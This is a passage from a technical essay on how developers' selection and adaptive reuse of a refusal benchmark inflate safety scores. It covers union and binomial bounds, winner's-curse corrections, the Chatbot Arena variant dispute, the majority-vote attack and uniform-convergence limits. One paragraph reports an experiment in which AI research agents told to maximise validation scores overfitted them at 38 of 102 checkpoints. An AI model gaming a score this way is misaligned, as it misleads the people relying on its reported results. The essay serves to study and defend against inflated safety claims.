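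Selection therefore multiplies the Hoeffding margin by about 1.6 and the zero-failure bound by almost 2.8, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm and the bound with the logarithm itself. The zero-failure bound needs this larger correction. Suppose all 200 snapshots truly fail on 1% of prompts. Each then has a 0.66% chance of passing all 500, and the chance that at least one does is 73%, assuming independent errors. A developer who applied the rule of three to that snapshot would claim a failure rate of at most 0.6%, when the true rate is 1%.

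### Tighter bounds when failures are rare

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. At a failure rate of 5% the variance is only 0.0475. *Bernstein's inequality*, which Sergei Bernstein developed in the 1920s, takes this into account. With $L=\ln(N/\delta)$ for a list of $N$ models, it guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every model on the list satisfies

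$$R(f)-\hat R_n(f)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2R(f)(1-R(f))\,L}{n}}+\frac{L}{3n}.$$

The true risk appears on both sides of the inequality, so the tester solves for the largest value that satisfies it. When failures are rare, the square-root term is small, and the last term, which shrinks like $1/n$, matters more.

A still tighter bound uses the *binary Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two failure rates $q$ and $p$ are:

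$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

A fixed model with true rate $p$ has a score of $q$ or lower, for $q<p$, with probability at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(q,p)}$. After the union bound, the tester can rule out every true rate for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_n,R)$ exceeds $L/n$. At $q=0$ the divergence is $-\ln(1-p)$, so the bound becomes $(1-p)^n$, which is the exact probability of a score of zero. Replacing the divergence with the smaller quantity $2(p-q)^2$ gives Hoeffding's inequality. This loosens the bound only a little near 50% but a great deal near zero. For a score of 2.6% and a true rate of 6.6%, the divergence is about 0.0166, while $2(p-q)^2$ is 0.0032.

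The table gives upper bounds at 95% confidence for a snapshot with 13 failures in 500, a score of 2.6%. The bounds are one-sided because the concern is that the score is too low.

| Method | Snapshot named in advance | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| Bernstein | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Exact binomial | 4.1% | 6.1% |

For a pass-or-fail benchmark, there is little reason to use any bound other than the exact binomial. In the example, correcting for the selection among 200 snapshots raises this bound by only two percentage points, from 4.1% to 6.1%, which is enough to include the true rate of 5%. The Kullback–Leibler bound also holds for independent partial marks between 0 and 1.

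### Snapshots that fail on the same prompts

The bias calculation so far assumes independent errors, but snapshots of one model often fail on the same test items, and the union bound doesn't account for this overlap. If all 200 snapshots were identical, they would get the same score, so choosing the lowest would introduce no bias.

For intermediate cases, we can split each score's error into a part that all the snapshots share and a part of its own. If any two scores have correlation $\rho$, the shared part has variance $\rho s^2$ and each separate part has variance $(1-\rho)s^2$. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which snapshot wins and averages out to zero. Only the separate parts contribute to the bias, which is therefore at most

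$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)\ln k}.$$

A correlation of 0.75 between errors halves the bias. In the example, the best score would then be about 3.7% under the normal approximation, compared with 2.3% if the errors were independent.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, consider a provider that tests 27 related variants and publishes the best one's lead over a rival. Depending on how similar the variants are, the lead has to clear the same threshold as if the provider had tested between 5 and 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen also show that the tester should use the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average. If 26 variants are near-copies and one is quite different, the average correlation is high, but the different one still gives the provider an extra chance of a lucky score.

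A developer with the full table of passes and failures doesn't have to assume a correlation. They can redraw the 500 prompts from the table many times, with replacement, and record the largest error across the snapshots each time. The 95th percentile of these errors is an approximate margin that allows for the overlap. This method is risky for very low failure rates, because a snapshot with no failures in the table has none in any redrawn sample either, so its estimated error is always zero.

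### Correcting the winner's own score

The union bound covers all 200 scores, although the developer needs a claim about only one of them. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winning estimate directly, accounting for the fact that it was chosen because it was the highest.

Suppose the winner's score is 2.6% and the runner-up's is 2.8%, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.97 points. Given the runner-up's score, the winner had to score below 2.8% to win, so its score follows a bell curve with everything above 2.8% cut off. The corrected estimate is the true rate that would make a score from this truncated curve equally likely to fall above or below 2.6%. That rate is about 5.7%. If the runner-up had scored 4%, the cut-off would hardly matter and the corrected estimate would be 2.7%. A narrower lead makes it more likely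 that luck, rather than a lower true rate, decided the winner.

The same calculation gives a confidence interval if we replace the one-half with 2.5% and 97.5%. Its coverage is correct even if we look only at the benchmarks on which this particular snapshot wins, a stronger guarantee than the union bound's. But the interval can be enormous after a near tie, because a score just below the cut-off is compatible with a very wide range of true rates. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend, for most purposes, a hybrid that first computes a wide interval valid for all the candidates at once and then applies the truncated calculation within it. The hybrid guarantees coverage only on average over the possible winners.

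Their main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. In simulations based on its results, the usual estimate for the best site was too high nearly 90% of the time, and the usual 95% interval covered the truth less than 82% of the time. But in the actual data, the San Jose site was so far ahead, with a gain of more than \$6,500 per person, that the correction changed the estimate by at most \$3. The programme later did badly at 12 other sites, which the winner's curse could not explain. The correction mattered much more for neighbourhoods chosen by their estimated effect on children's later incomes, because the leaders were closer together. The average interval for these neighbourhoods was 1.1 percentile points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the fully conditional method.

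*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtains shorter intervals by adding randomness to the choice of winner, and suggests top-ranked leaderboard models as one application. These methods rely on scores being approximately normal, which is doubtful when there are only a handful of failures and plainly wrong when there are none. For a very low failure rate, the exact binomial bound with the union correction seems safer, though it is wider.

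### Twenty-seven private variants

All these corrections need information about the losing candidates, which developers often keep private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented a prominent case on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating, where higher is better. The rating measures what users like, not safety, but the selection problem is the same.

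Some companies tested several unreleased variants on the site and published a rating only for the one they released. To count the variants, the researchers collected about 5,900 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. One model then appeared publicly, in second place. Another 16 variants were on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

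The researchers then submitted their own models. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants of differing quality raised the best rating by about 50 points.

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting several copies and keeping the best.

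LMArena's objection to the simulation is stronger. LMArena argued in *Feedback on Figure 7* that a version showing a gain of about 100 points mixed up luck with real differences between variants. It also said that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. When LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one gained only about 11 points.

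The two sides' figures are closer than they look. With 3,000 votes, the paper gives a rating a standard error of 6.3 points, and for 50 identical variants its formula, $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$, gives a gain of 17.7 points. As in the snapshot example, the formula overstates the bias, which would average about 14 points for 50 independent normal errors. If the variants' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula puts the winner about 59 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 91% of the variance in the ratings, so about 53 of those points reflect a better model and only 5 or so reflect luck. LMArena was therefore right that the winner's curse in the released model's rating was probably small. The paper's complaint about fairness still holds, because a company that can test 27 variants has a better chance of finding a good one than a company that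 tests one.

LMArena also argued that the bias fades as users cast new votes after a release. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the company's ratings as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Under its April 2026 policy, the site, now called Arena, marks the rating of any model tested before release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. A safety benchmark with 500 fixed prompts has no built-in source of new data. Rerunning the winner on the same prompts would average out the randomness in its responses, but not the luck in which prompts the benchmark contains.

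### When the reader does not know how many models were tried

A published score of 2.6% looks the same whether the developer tested one snapshot or 10,000. The exact binomial bound does not.

| Models tried | Upper bound after no failures in 500 | Upper bound after 13 failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

A reader who doesn't know the number of models, $k$, can't tell which row applies and can't infer $k$ from the winning score. A score of zero failures might come from testing one very safe model or from picking the luckiest of many mediocre ones.

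A reader can calculate how many models a developer could have tried before a claim about the chosen one is no longer supported. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes all 500 prompts with probability 0.0066. If the developer tried $k$ models and chose one with no failures, the result supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence only if $0.0066k\le0.05$, so $k$ can be at most seven.

Yang and Chen apply this idea to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on fixed test questions. The top model in its first version led its rival by 2.61 standard errors, which is convincing for a single attempt. Under the union bound, the lead would remain significant with up to 11 hidden variants. If the variants were about as similar to each other as models in some public families, the limit rises to between 13 and 17, which is still fewer than the 27 that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.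 Even before any correction for hidden variants, 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different providers were too small to be significant.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, asked for a footnote for each top model stating how many variants the company tested and how they scored. For a safety benchmark, the count would be enough for the union bound, and the full table of results would allow a tighter correction. Yang and Chen add that the developer needs a record of how it fixed the list before seeing any scores, because none of these corrections is valid if the developer built some of the models in response to earlier results.

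## What changes when later models depend on earlier scores?

Developers usually test a snapshot, look at the result, change the training data, and test the new version on the same prompts, rather than testing a fixed list of models. This is *adaptive selection*. Developers build some of the models in response to earlier scores, so those models depend on the test data. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that adaptive selection can make a company's internal benchmark unreliable, just as it can a public competition.

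The margin for a list of 200 models then no longer applies, even if the developer tests exactly 200 models and publishes every score.

### Why counting the tested models is not enough

The proof for a finite list applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model, which is valid only because no model on the list depends on the prompts. Under adaptive selection, later models depend on the prompts through the earlier scores, so the proof no longer applies.

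Suppose a developer tests one model, then builds and tests model A if it passes or model B if it fails. For each of A and B, at most 5% of possible benchmarks give a score outside the single-model margin. But these may be different benchmarks for A than for B, and the first result may lead the developer to build whichever model the benchmark scores outside the margin. The chance that the second score is misleading can then be as high as 10%. A valid bound therefore has to cover all three models, even though the developer tests only two.

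The number of models that would have been built if earlier scores had been different grows quickly with the number of rounds. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe these alternatives as an implicit and potentially very large multiple-comparisons problem. They call it the "garden of forking paths", a name they take from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

### Counting feedback histories

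A *feedback history* is the sequence of test-set results that developers have seen so far. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that a union bound over all possible histories restores a guarantee. The argument for a final model with no failures is as follows.

1. Imagine a rule, fixed before anyone draws the prompts, that maps each possible history to the model the developers would build next. The rule may use their training data, their expertise and any random choices, provided these are independent of the test prompts.
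2. Each history now determines one model, which does not depend on the prompts drawn. The models that could have arisen therefore form a fixed list, and the released model is on it.
3. If there are $H$ models on this list, the zero-failure bound for a fixed list applies with $H$ in place of $N$:
$$p=1-\left(\frac{\delta}{H}\right)^{1/n}\;\le\;\frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The argument holds even if nobody writes the rule down or knows it, as long as the prompts influence the developers only through the recorded feedback. But $H$ counts every model that could have arisen, not just those the developers tested. Adaptivity therefore loosens the bound through the logarithm of the number of possible histories.

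With three rounds of pass or fail, for example, there is one possible first model, two possible second models (one after a pass and one after a failure) and four possible third models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) represents these possibilities as a tree with a model at each branching point. The developers test only the three models along one path through the tree, but the union bound has to cover all seven.

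### Retrying until a model passes

Suppose a separate team holds the 500 prompts and tells the developers only whether a model passed all of them. The developers revise the model each time it doesn't pass, release the first version that does, and give up after 200 attempts.

This procedure is adaptive, but the developers can reach each attempt only by failing all the earlier ones, so the tree has a single branch with 200 models on it. They could in principle have written down in advance which model to try first, which to try after one failure, and so on. The bound is therefore $1-(0.05/200)^{1/500}$, or 1.6%, the same as for 200 snapshots fixed beforehand.

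The calculation uses a maximum number of attempts, but developers can avoid setting one by dividing the acceptable error unequally among attempts. If attempt $t$ gets a share of $0.05/(t(t+1))$, the shares never total more than 0.05, however many attempts there are. A pass on the tenth attempt then supports a bound of 1.5%, and a pass on the 200th supports 2.7%.

The correction stays small only if the developers learn nothing except that the last model failed. If someone mentions that it failed on only two prompts, or that the failures mostly concerned chemistry, the tree has more branches and the correction grows.

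### Richer feedback

Suppose instead that the developers see pass or fail for each model and continue for 200 rounds whatever the results. (A pass may now mean any fixed standard, such as at most ten failures.) Each result doubles the number of histories, so the number of models that could have arisen is

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{199}=2^{200}-1.$$

Its logarithm is about 138.6. Adding $\ln 20\approx3.0$ and dividing by 500 gives 0.283, and the exact bound is $1-e^{-0.283}$, or 25%.

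An exact score on 500 prompts can take 501 values, from 0 to 500 failures. The last of 200 models can therefore follow any of $501^{199}$ sequences of earlier scores. Including the earlier models increases the count by only about 0.2%. The natural logarithm of the total is about 1,237, and the bound is $1-e^{-2.48}$, or 92%.

A list of results for each prompt contains even more information than an exact score. There are $2^{500}$ possible patterns of passes and failures, so after one round the next model could be any of $2^{500}$. The bound is then $1-\tfrac12(0.05)^{1/500}$, or 50%. Each further round halves the gap between the bound and 100%. After four rounds the bound is 94%, which is higher than after 200 rounds of exact scores.

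| What the developers see | Models that could have arisen | Upper bound after no failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass, up to 200 attempts | 200 | 1.6% |
| Pass or fail for 200 rounds, without stopping | about $10^{60}$ | 25% |
| One round of results for each prompt | about $10^{150}$ | 50% |
| Exact scores for 200 rounds | about $10^{537}$ | 92% |

All four bounds are at 95% confidence, and all four final models have the same perfect score. The bounds differ only because the developers could have learned more about the test set in some cases than in others. An exact score can reveal as much as nine pass-or-fail results, and a list of results for each prompt can reveal as much as 500.

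### Limits on the proof, not estimates of the failure rate

A bound of 92% means that this argument can't exclude any failure rate below 92%. The model's true failure rate may be much lower, and its score may not be inflated at all. The bound is this high because the union bound has to cover every way of responding to the feedback, including the most harmful. Suppose a team receives 200 exact scores but ignores them and tests the 200 snapshots it had already planned to test. Its list does not depend on the prompts, so a bound of 1.6% is valid. If another team tested the same snapshots, got the same scores and released the same model, but couldn't show that it had ignored the scores, it could prove only the 92% bound.

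The bound also depends on how carefully we count the possible scores. Suppose the developers declare in advance that they will make no claim if any score differs from the previous one by more than five failures. Each score after the first can then take at most 11 values instead of 501, and the bound for the same model falls from 92% to 62%.

When developers see a result for each prompt, the simple count of possible histories can be far too high or far too low. The 50% bound assumes that they see a numbered list of passes and failures but not the prompts. Since the prompts are independent draws, a failure's position on the list carries no information, and after one round only the total matters. A refined count has 501 histories instead of $2^{500}$, which lowers the bound to 1.8%. But developers who want to repair failures usually read the prompts that caused them. The feedback history then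 includes the text, so the number of possible histories has no useful limit and the argument gives no useful bound. A developer with the text of all 500 prompts could even build a model that refuses only those prompts.

### The majority-vote attack

These bounds allow for the worst possible use of feedback. Blum and Hardt describe a simple procedure that uses feedback to seriously inflate a score without access to the test items. It applies to a competition where each item has a hidden label, 0 or 1.

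1. The attacker submits $k$ lists of random guesses and sees the score of each.
2. The attacker discards every list that got more than half of the labels wrong.
3. For each item, the attacker takes a majority vote among the remaining lists and submits the result.

No list contains any knowledge of the task, so the vote is right about half the time on new items, but it does better on the $n$ test items. The fraction of test labels that a random list gets right varies around one half with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The lists that survive step 2 beat one half by about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on average, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any one test item. Together, the roughly $k/2$ surviving lists give the correct label an expected lead of about $0.4k/\sqrt n$ votes, while the random variation in that lead is about $\sqrt{k/2}$ votes. The expected lead is therefore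 roughly $0.56\sqrt{k/n}$ times the random variation. Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability at least two thirds, the final submission's measured error is below one half by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

The attack also applies to the refusal benchmark. Suppose a coin toss, made once for each possible wording of a request, determines whether a model refuses or complies. The model's true failure rate is 50%. The developer tests 200 such models, keeps those that fail on at most half of the 500 prompts, and builds a final model that refuses whenever most of the kept models would. The final model fails on about 36% of the benchmark prompts but on 50% of new ones.

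The gap of 14 points is much larger than selection alone would produce, since the best of the 200 random models would score about 44%. A naive union bound over the 201 models tested gives a margin of 9.5 points, which the gap should exceed at most 5% of the time, but with this procedure it does so in nearly every run. The developer used only one bit of information about each random model (whether to keep it), so counting histories gives $2^{200}$ possible final models and a Hoeffding margin of 38 points, which covers the gap. With 2,000 random models instead of 200, the final model would fail on only about 13% of the benchmark prompts, but still on half of new ones.

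Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, note that in this kind of attack the attacker can choose all the random submissions in advance, and only the final combination depends on the scores. One adaptive model after 200 fixed ones is therefore enough to invalidate the ordinary correction. Rounding the scores does not necessarily help, because Blum and Hardt's proof holds even if each reported score is wrong by up to $1/\sqrt n$, which is 4.5 points for 500 prompts.

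For exact scores, the history count gives a margin of order $\sqrt{k\ln n/n}$. The attack produces a gap of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so in the worst case the margin is too large by at most a logarithmic factor. Getting back to the fixed list's $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ would therefore require an assumption about how developers behave. Even a perfect score can be worthless, because an attacker who can see the test items but not their labels can work out every label from a number of exact scores of order $n/\ln n$, which is fewer than the number of items. Feldman and colleagues cite this as a classical result of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi.

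### From coin tosses to ordinary methods

Developers don't submit random guesses, but a common way of building a classifier can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were coin tosses unrelated to the attributes. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier by vote. The classifier was right on more than 63% of the held-out examples and about 50% of fresh ones. The analyst's mistake was to use the same held-out set to check individual attributes and to test the classifier built from them.

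Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested attacks on saved results from four real language-model benchmarks. Each submission before the last was a random router, a rule that sends each prompt to one of two existing models, and the final submission was a majority vote of routers. In one version, the attacker saw a router's results on each task only if no earlier router had matched or beaten it on every task. The final router ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the figure was 49%. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and the benchmarks measured ability, not safety. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

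A low failure rate limits how many percentage points the score can be inflated by. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating $n$ as the number of test items that remain hard to classify, because an analyst normally starts with a good model. If a model handles 450 of the 500 prompts reliably and is unsure about 50, a majority vote can benefit from chance only on those 50, so the overall score can't be inflated by more than 10 points. That may still be serious for a safety claim, since a true failure rate of 5% could appear as 1%.

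Feldman and colleagues also think that a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out the more sophisticated attacks by accident. Intent does seem to affect how much scores inflate. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents access to the validation data and told them to do whatever it took to maximise the validation score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Real teams have usually inflated their scores far less.

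### Hardness results

The majority-vote attack exploits a test set that returns accurate scores. Two theorems limit how well the holder of the prompts can defend against such attacks by reporting something other than the plain score. They concern *statistical queries*, which are questions about how often some property holds in the whole distribution, such as a model's true failure rate. The holder of $n$ samples must answer each query to within a small constant error, and the analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

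If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, the sample average is accurate for a number of queries nearly exponential in $n$. For adaptive queries, Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than about $n^3$ queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about $n^2$, which the best efficient methods achieve. Both theorems assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

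The proofs construct an analyst who works out which samples the holder has. They use fingerprinting codes, which the computer scientists Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced for watermarking digital content, so that a publisher can trace a pirated copy to a customer who leaked it. The analyst similarly identifies the samples one by one from the answers to many carefully designed queries. Encryption hides each query's values at points outside the sample, so the holder can't use them to give a better answer. An analyst who knows nearly all the samples can easily ask a query on which they are unrepresentative. The model that refuses only the benchmark prompts corresponds to such a query.

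The theorems mean that no efficient scoring method can guarantee accurate answers under unlimited adaptive testing for every tester and every distribution. They do not show that a benchmark is safe for up to $n^2$ tests (250,000 for 500 prompts), because that figure ignores constants and applies to methods that deliberately disguise the scores. With exact scores, the majority-vote attack produces a large gap when $k$ is comparable to $n$. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any method that doesn't use randomness after about $n$ queries, up to logarithmic factors.

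The theorems show that a harmful sequence of queries exists, but they don't imply that ordinary developers will get misleading scores. The analyst who asks these queries is deliberately trying to expose the sample, and has the unusual advantage of choosing the distribution and hiding secret keys in it. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who already knew the distribution would have little need to ask about it. They therefore have one algorithm choose the distribution and another, which knows nothing about that choice, ask the queries. The limit of about $n^2$ still holds, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. They also show that, in this fairer setting, attacks with the structure shared by all known attacks can't defeat a sample holder with unlimited computing power.

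The theorems also depend on two other conditions, and better results may be possible when either is relaxed. First, the method must work for every distribution. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) points out that the existing barriers to more efficient methods depend on this assumption. Second, the method must answer every query accurately, but a developer may need only the failure rate of the model it finally releases. Blum and Hardt avoid the barrier by requiring an accurate score only for the best model so far.

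## Can the guarantee cover every model that could have been trained?

Counting feedback histories gives no useful bound once developers have read the prompts that their models fail. An obvious alternative is to ignore what the developers saw and bound the supremum deviation over every model that training could produce. The architecture fixes this class before anyone draws the prompts, so the class doesn't depend on them, and it includes the released model however the developers used the scores.

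Extending the guarantee to every model that could have been trained fails because the class is far too large. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has about $2^{1.28\times10^{11}}$ possible settings. For 500 prompts, the finite-class formula gives a margin of about 940,000 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points would take 4.4 trillion prompts. A better proof wouldn't help, because the class contains a model that refuses only the 500 benchmark prompts, so the supremum deviation is close to 1.

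### How little capacity memorising takes

Such a model doesn't need billions of weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with $2n+d$ parameters can give any labels to any $n$ distinct inputs, where each input is a list of $d$ numbers. One way to build it uses a single layer of units that output $\max(z,0)$:

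$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0).$$

1. Choose a direction $a$ in which the inputs all have different positions $z_i=a\cdot x_i$, and number them from left to right.
2. Place the thresholds between them, so that $b_1<z_1<b_2<z_2<\dots<b_n<z_n$. Unit $j$ is then off for every input before the $j$th and on from the $j$th onwards.
3. Choose $w_1$ to give the first input its label. Then choose $w_2$ to correct the second input, which leaves the first unchanged, and continue to the last.

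With three units for each input instead of one, the network can produce a narrow spike at each listed position and zero elsewhere. If 4,096 numbers represent each prompt, a network with 7,096 parameters can refuse the 500 benchmark prompts and comply with almost everything else.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training would find such weights by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. They left the network and its training settings unchanged, and it still fitted every training label. Training took only a small constant factor longer. On new images the network was right 9.78% of the time, which is about chance. When trained on the true labels, it also fitted every training image, but it was right on 85.75% of new ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random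 labels. With standard methods of discouraging memorisation, it still fitted about 90%.

A bound based on the capacity of the whole class depends on the class and the number of examples. Both were the same for the two sets of labels, so the bound must allow for a gap of 90 points even when the actual gap is 14. These gaps are between training data and new data, whereas a held-out benchmark plays no direct part in training. But the class of all trainable models includes models that someone might train on the benchmark, so the bound has to cover those too.

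### Keeping only the models that training finds

We could instead restrict the class to the models that training tends to find, in the hope that they are simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label results are a problem for this approach. If training effectively chose only from simple networks, it could not have fitted random labels.

A defender of uniform convergence can answer that training explores a smaller class when the labels are real. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested the strongest version of this answer. They fixed the distribution and the training method, discarded a set of possible datasets with total probability $\delta$, and kept only the models that training produces on the rest. This is the smallest class that contains the trained model for every remaining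 dataset. They then looked for the largest gap between any of these models' true error and its error on any of these datasets.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on $m$ examples with labels $y=\pm1$. Each input has a short part that carries the signal, $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, and $D$ coordinates of random noise whose squared length is about 32. Training is one step of gradient descent from zero, which gives the signal part the weights $2mu$ and the noise part the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The table shows what each part adds to the output, multiplied by the correct label so that a positive total means a correct answer.

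| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36, correct |
| New example | 4 | close to 0 | about 4, correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

If $D$ is 1,000 times $m$, the noise adds a random amount of about 1 to the output for a new example, and the classifier gets only about one in 26,000 new examples wrong. But it gets every example wrong in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed set is as likely to come up as the original. If we keep datasets with a total probability of at least 75%, we must therefore keep some dataset and its reversal. The model trained on one has an error of 100% on the other and a true error near zero, so the supremum deviation is nearly 1 even though every model in the class is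 good.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network's error on new points fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved the training points to the opposite sphere and changed the labels to match, the network still misclassified all of them.

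"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" also computes published bounds that measure a network's capacity by the size of its weights. For a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits, one image at a time, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training images, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. The bounds behaved better when each training step used more images. The paper's theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on complexity, and the extension to deep networks in general is a conjecture.

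The direction of the error matters for a safety score because a developer worries about a bad model that looks good, whereas the misleading dataset in the linear example makes a good model look terrible. No model in the restricted class has a high true error, so no score can understate a model's true error by much. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they point out that existing techniques control both directions and are hard to convert to one-sided bounds. A developer can't assume that every model in the class is good, since the test is meant to establish that. If some of the training runs use the benchmark's prompts, the restricted class contains models that memorise them, and a bad model can again look good.

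Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that in such examples the trained model belongs to no fixed class with a tight two-sided bound. They apply uniform convergence to a stand-in, $g$, that behaves like the trained model $\hat f$ but comes from a simpler class:

$$\mathbb E[R(\hat f)-\hat R_n(\hat f)]=\mathbb E[R(\hat f)-R(g)]+\mathbb E[R(g)-\hat R_n(g)]+\mathbb E[\hat R_n(g)-\hat R_n(\hat f)].$$

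Uniform convergence bounds the middle term, and the other terms need separate arguments. In the linear example, the simplest stand-in would be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. For a form of linear regression with more parameters than data, Negrea and colleagues use as the stand-in the model that training would have produced from labels without noise. A later correction narrowed their result to conditions under which others had already proved that this form of regression works, but the proof by Negrea and colleagues still uses uniform convergence.

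The defence shows that uniform convergence can help explain why a large model generalises, but it is much less useful for certifying a particular language model. The first term on the right is the difference between the true risks of two models, and a developer would need to know a great deal about the distribution of prompts to bound it from theory alone.

### Charging models for the length of their descriptions

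A smaller class consists of models that a developer can describe briefly. There are $2^k$ strings of $k$ bits. If a *decoder*, a rule for turning strings into models, is fixed before anyone draws the prompts, the strings define a list of at most $2^k$ models. The finite-class bound then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list satisfies

$$\left|\hat R_n(f)-R(f)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

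For a model with no failures, the upper bound is at most $(k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. The bound covers all the strings, so it still holds if developers choose one after reading every prompt and score. A feedback history can serve as the description because it determines which model the developers build next.

The descriptions may also differ in length, as long as no description is the beginning of another. Then the sum of $2^{-|f|}$ over all models, where $|f|$ is the length of $f$'s description, is at most 1. The developer can give each model a share $\delta2^{-|f|}$ of the acceptable error, so each model's bound depends on the length of its own description. The table shows upper bounds at 95% confidence for a model with no failures.

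| Length of description | 500 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 80 bits | 11% | 0.12% |
| 426 bits | 45% | 0.6% |
| 1,032 bits | 76% | 1.4% |
| 800,000 bits | 100% | over 99.9% |

Eight bits can identify one of 256 snapshots, so the first row is close to the 1.6% bound for a list of 200 snapshots. Listing a large network's weights directly would take billions of bits, so researchers have looked for ways to compress the network enough to get a *non-vacuous* bound, one that rules out at least some poor level of performance, such as random guessing.

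*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including one with more than 800 million parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reported that those bounds were informative only for compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. It extended the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters by treating each word or word fragment, rather than each document, as a data point. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derived a bound that improves with model size if the training data grows in step. One reason is that larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are stored at lower precision.

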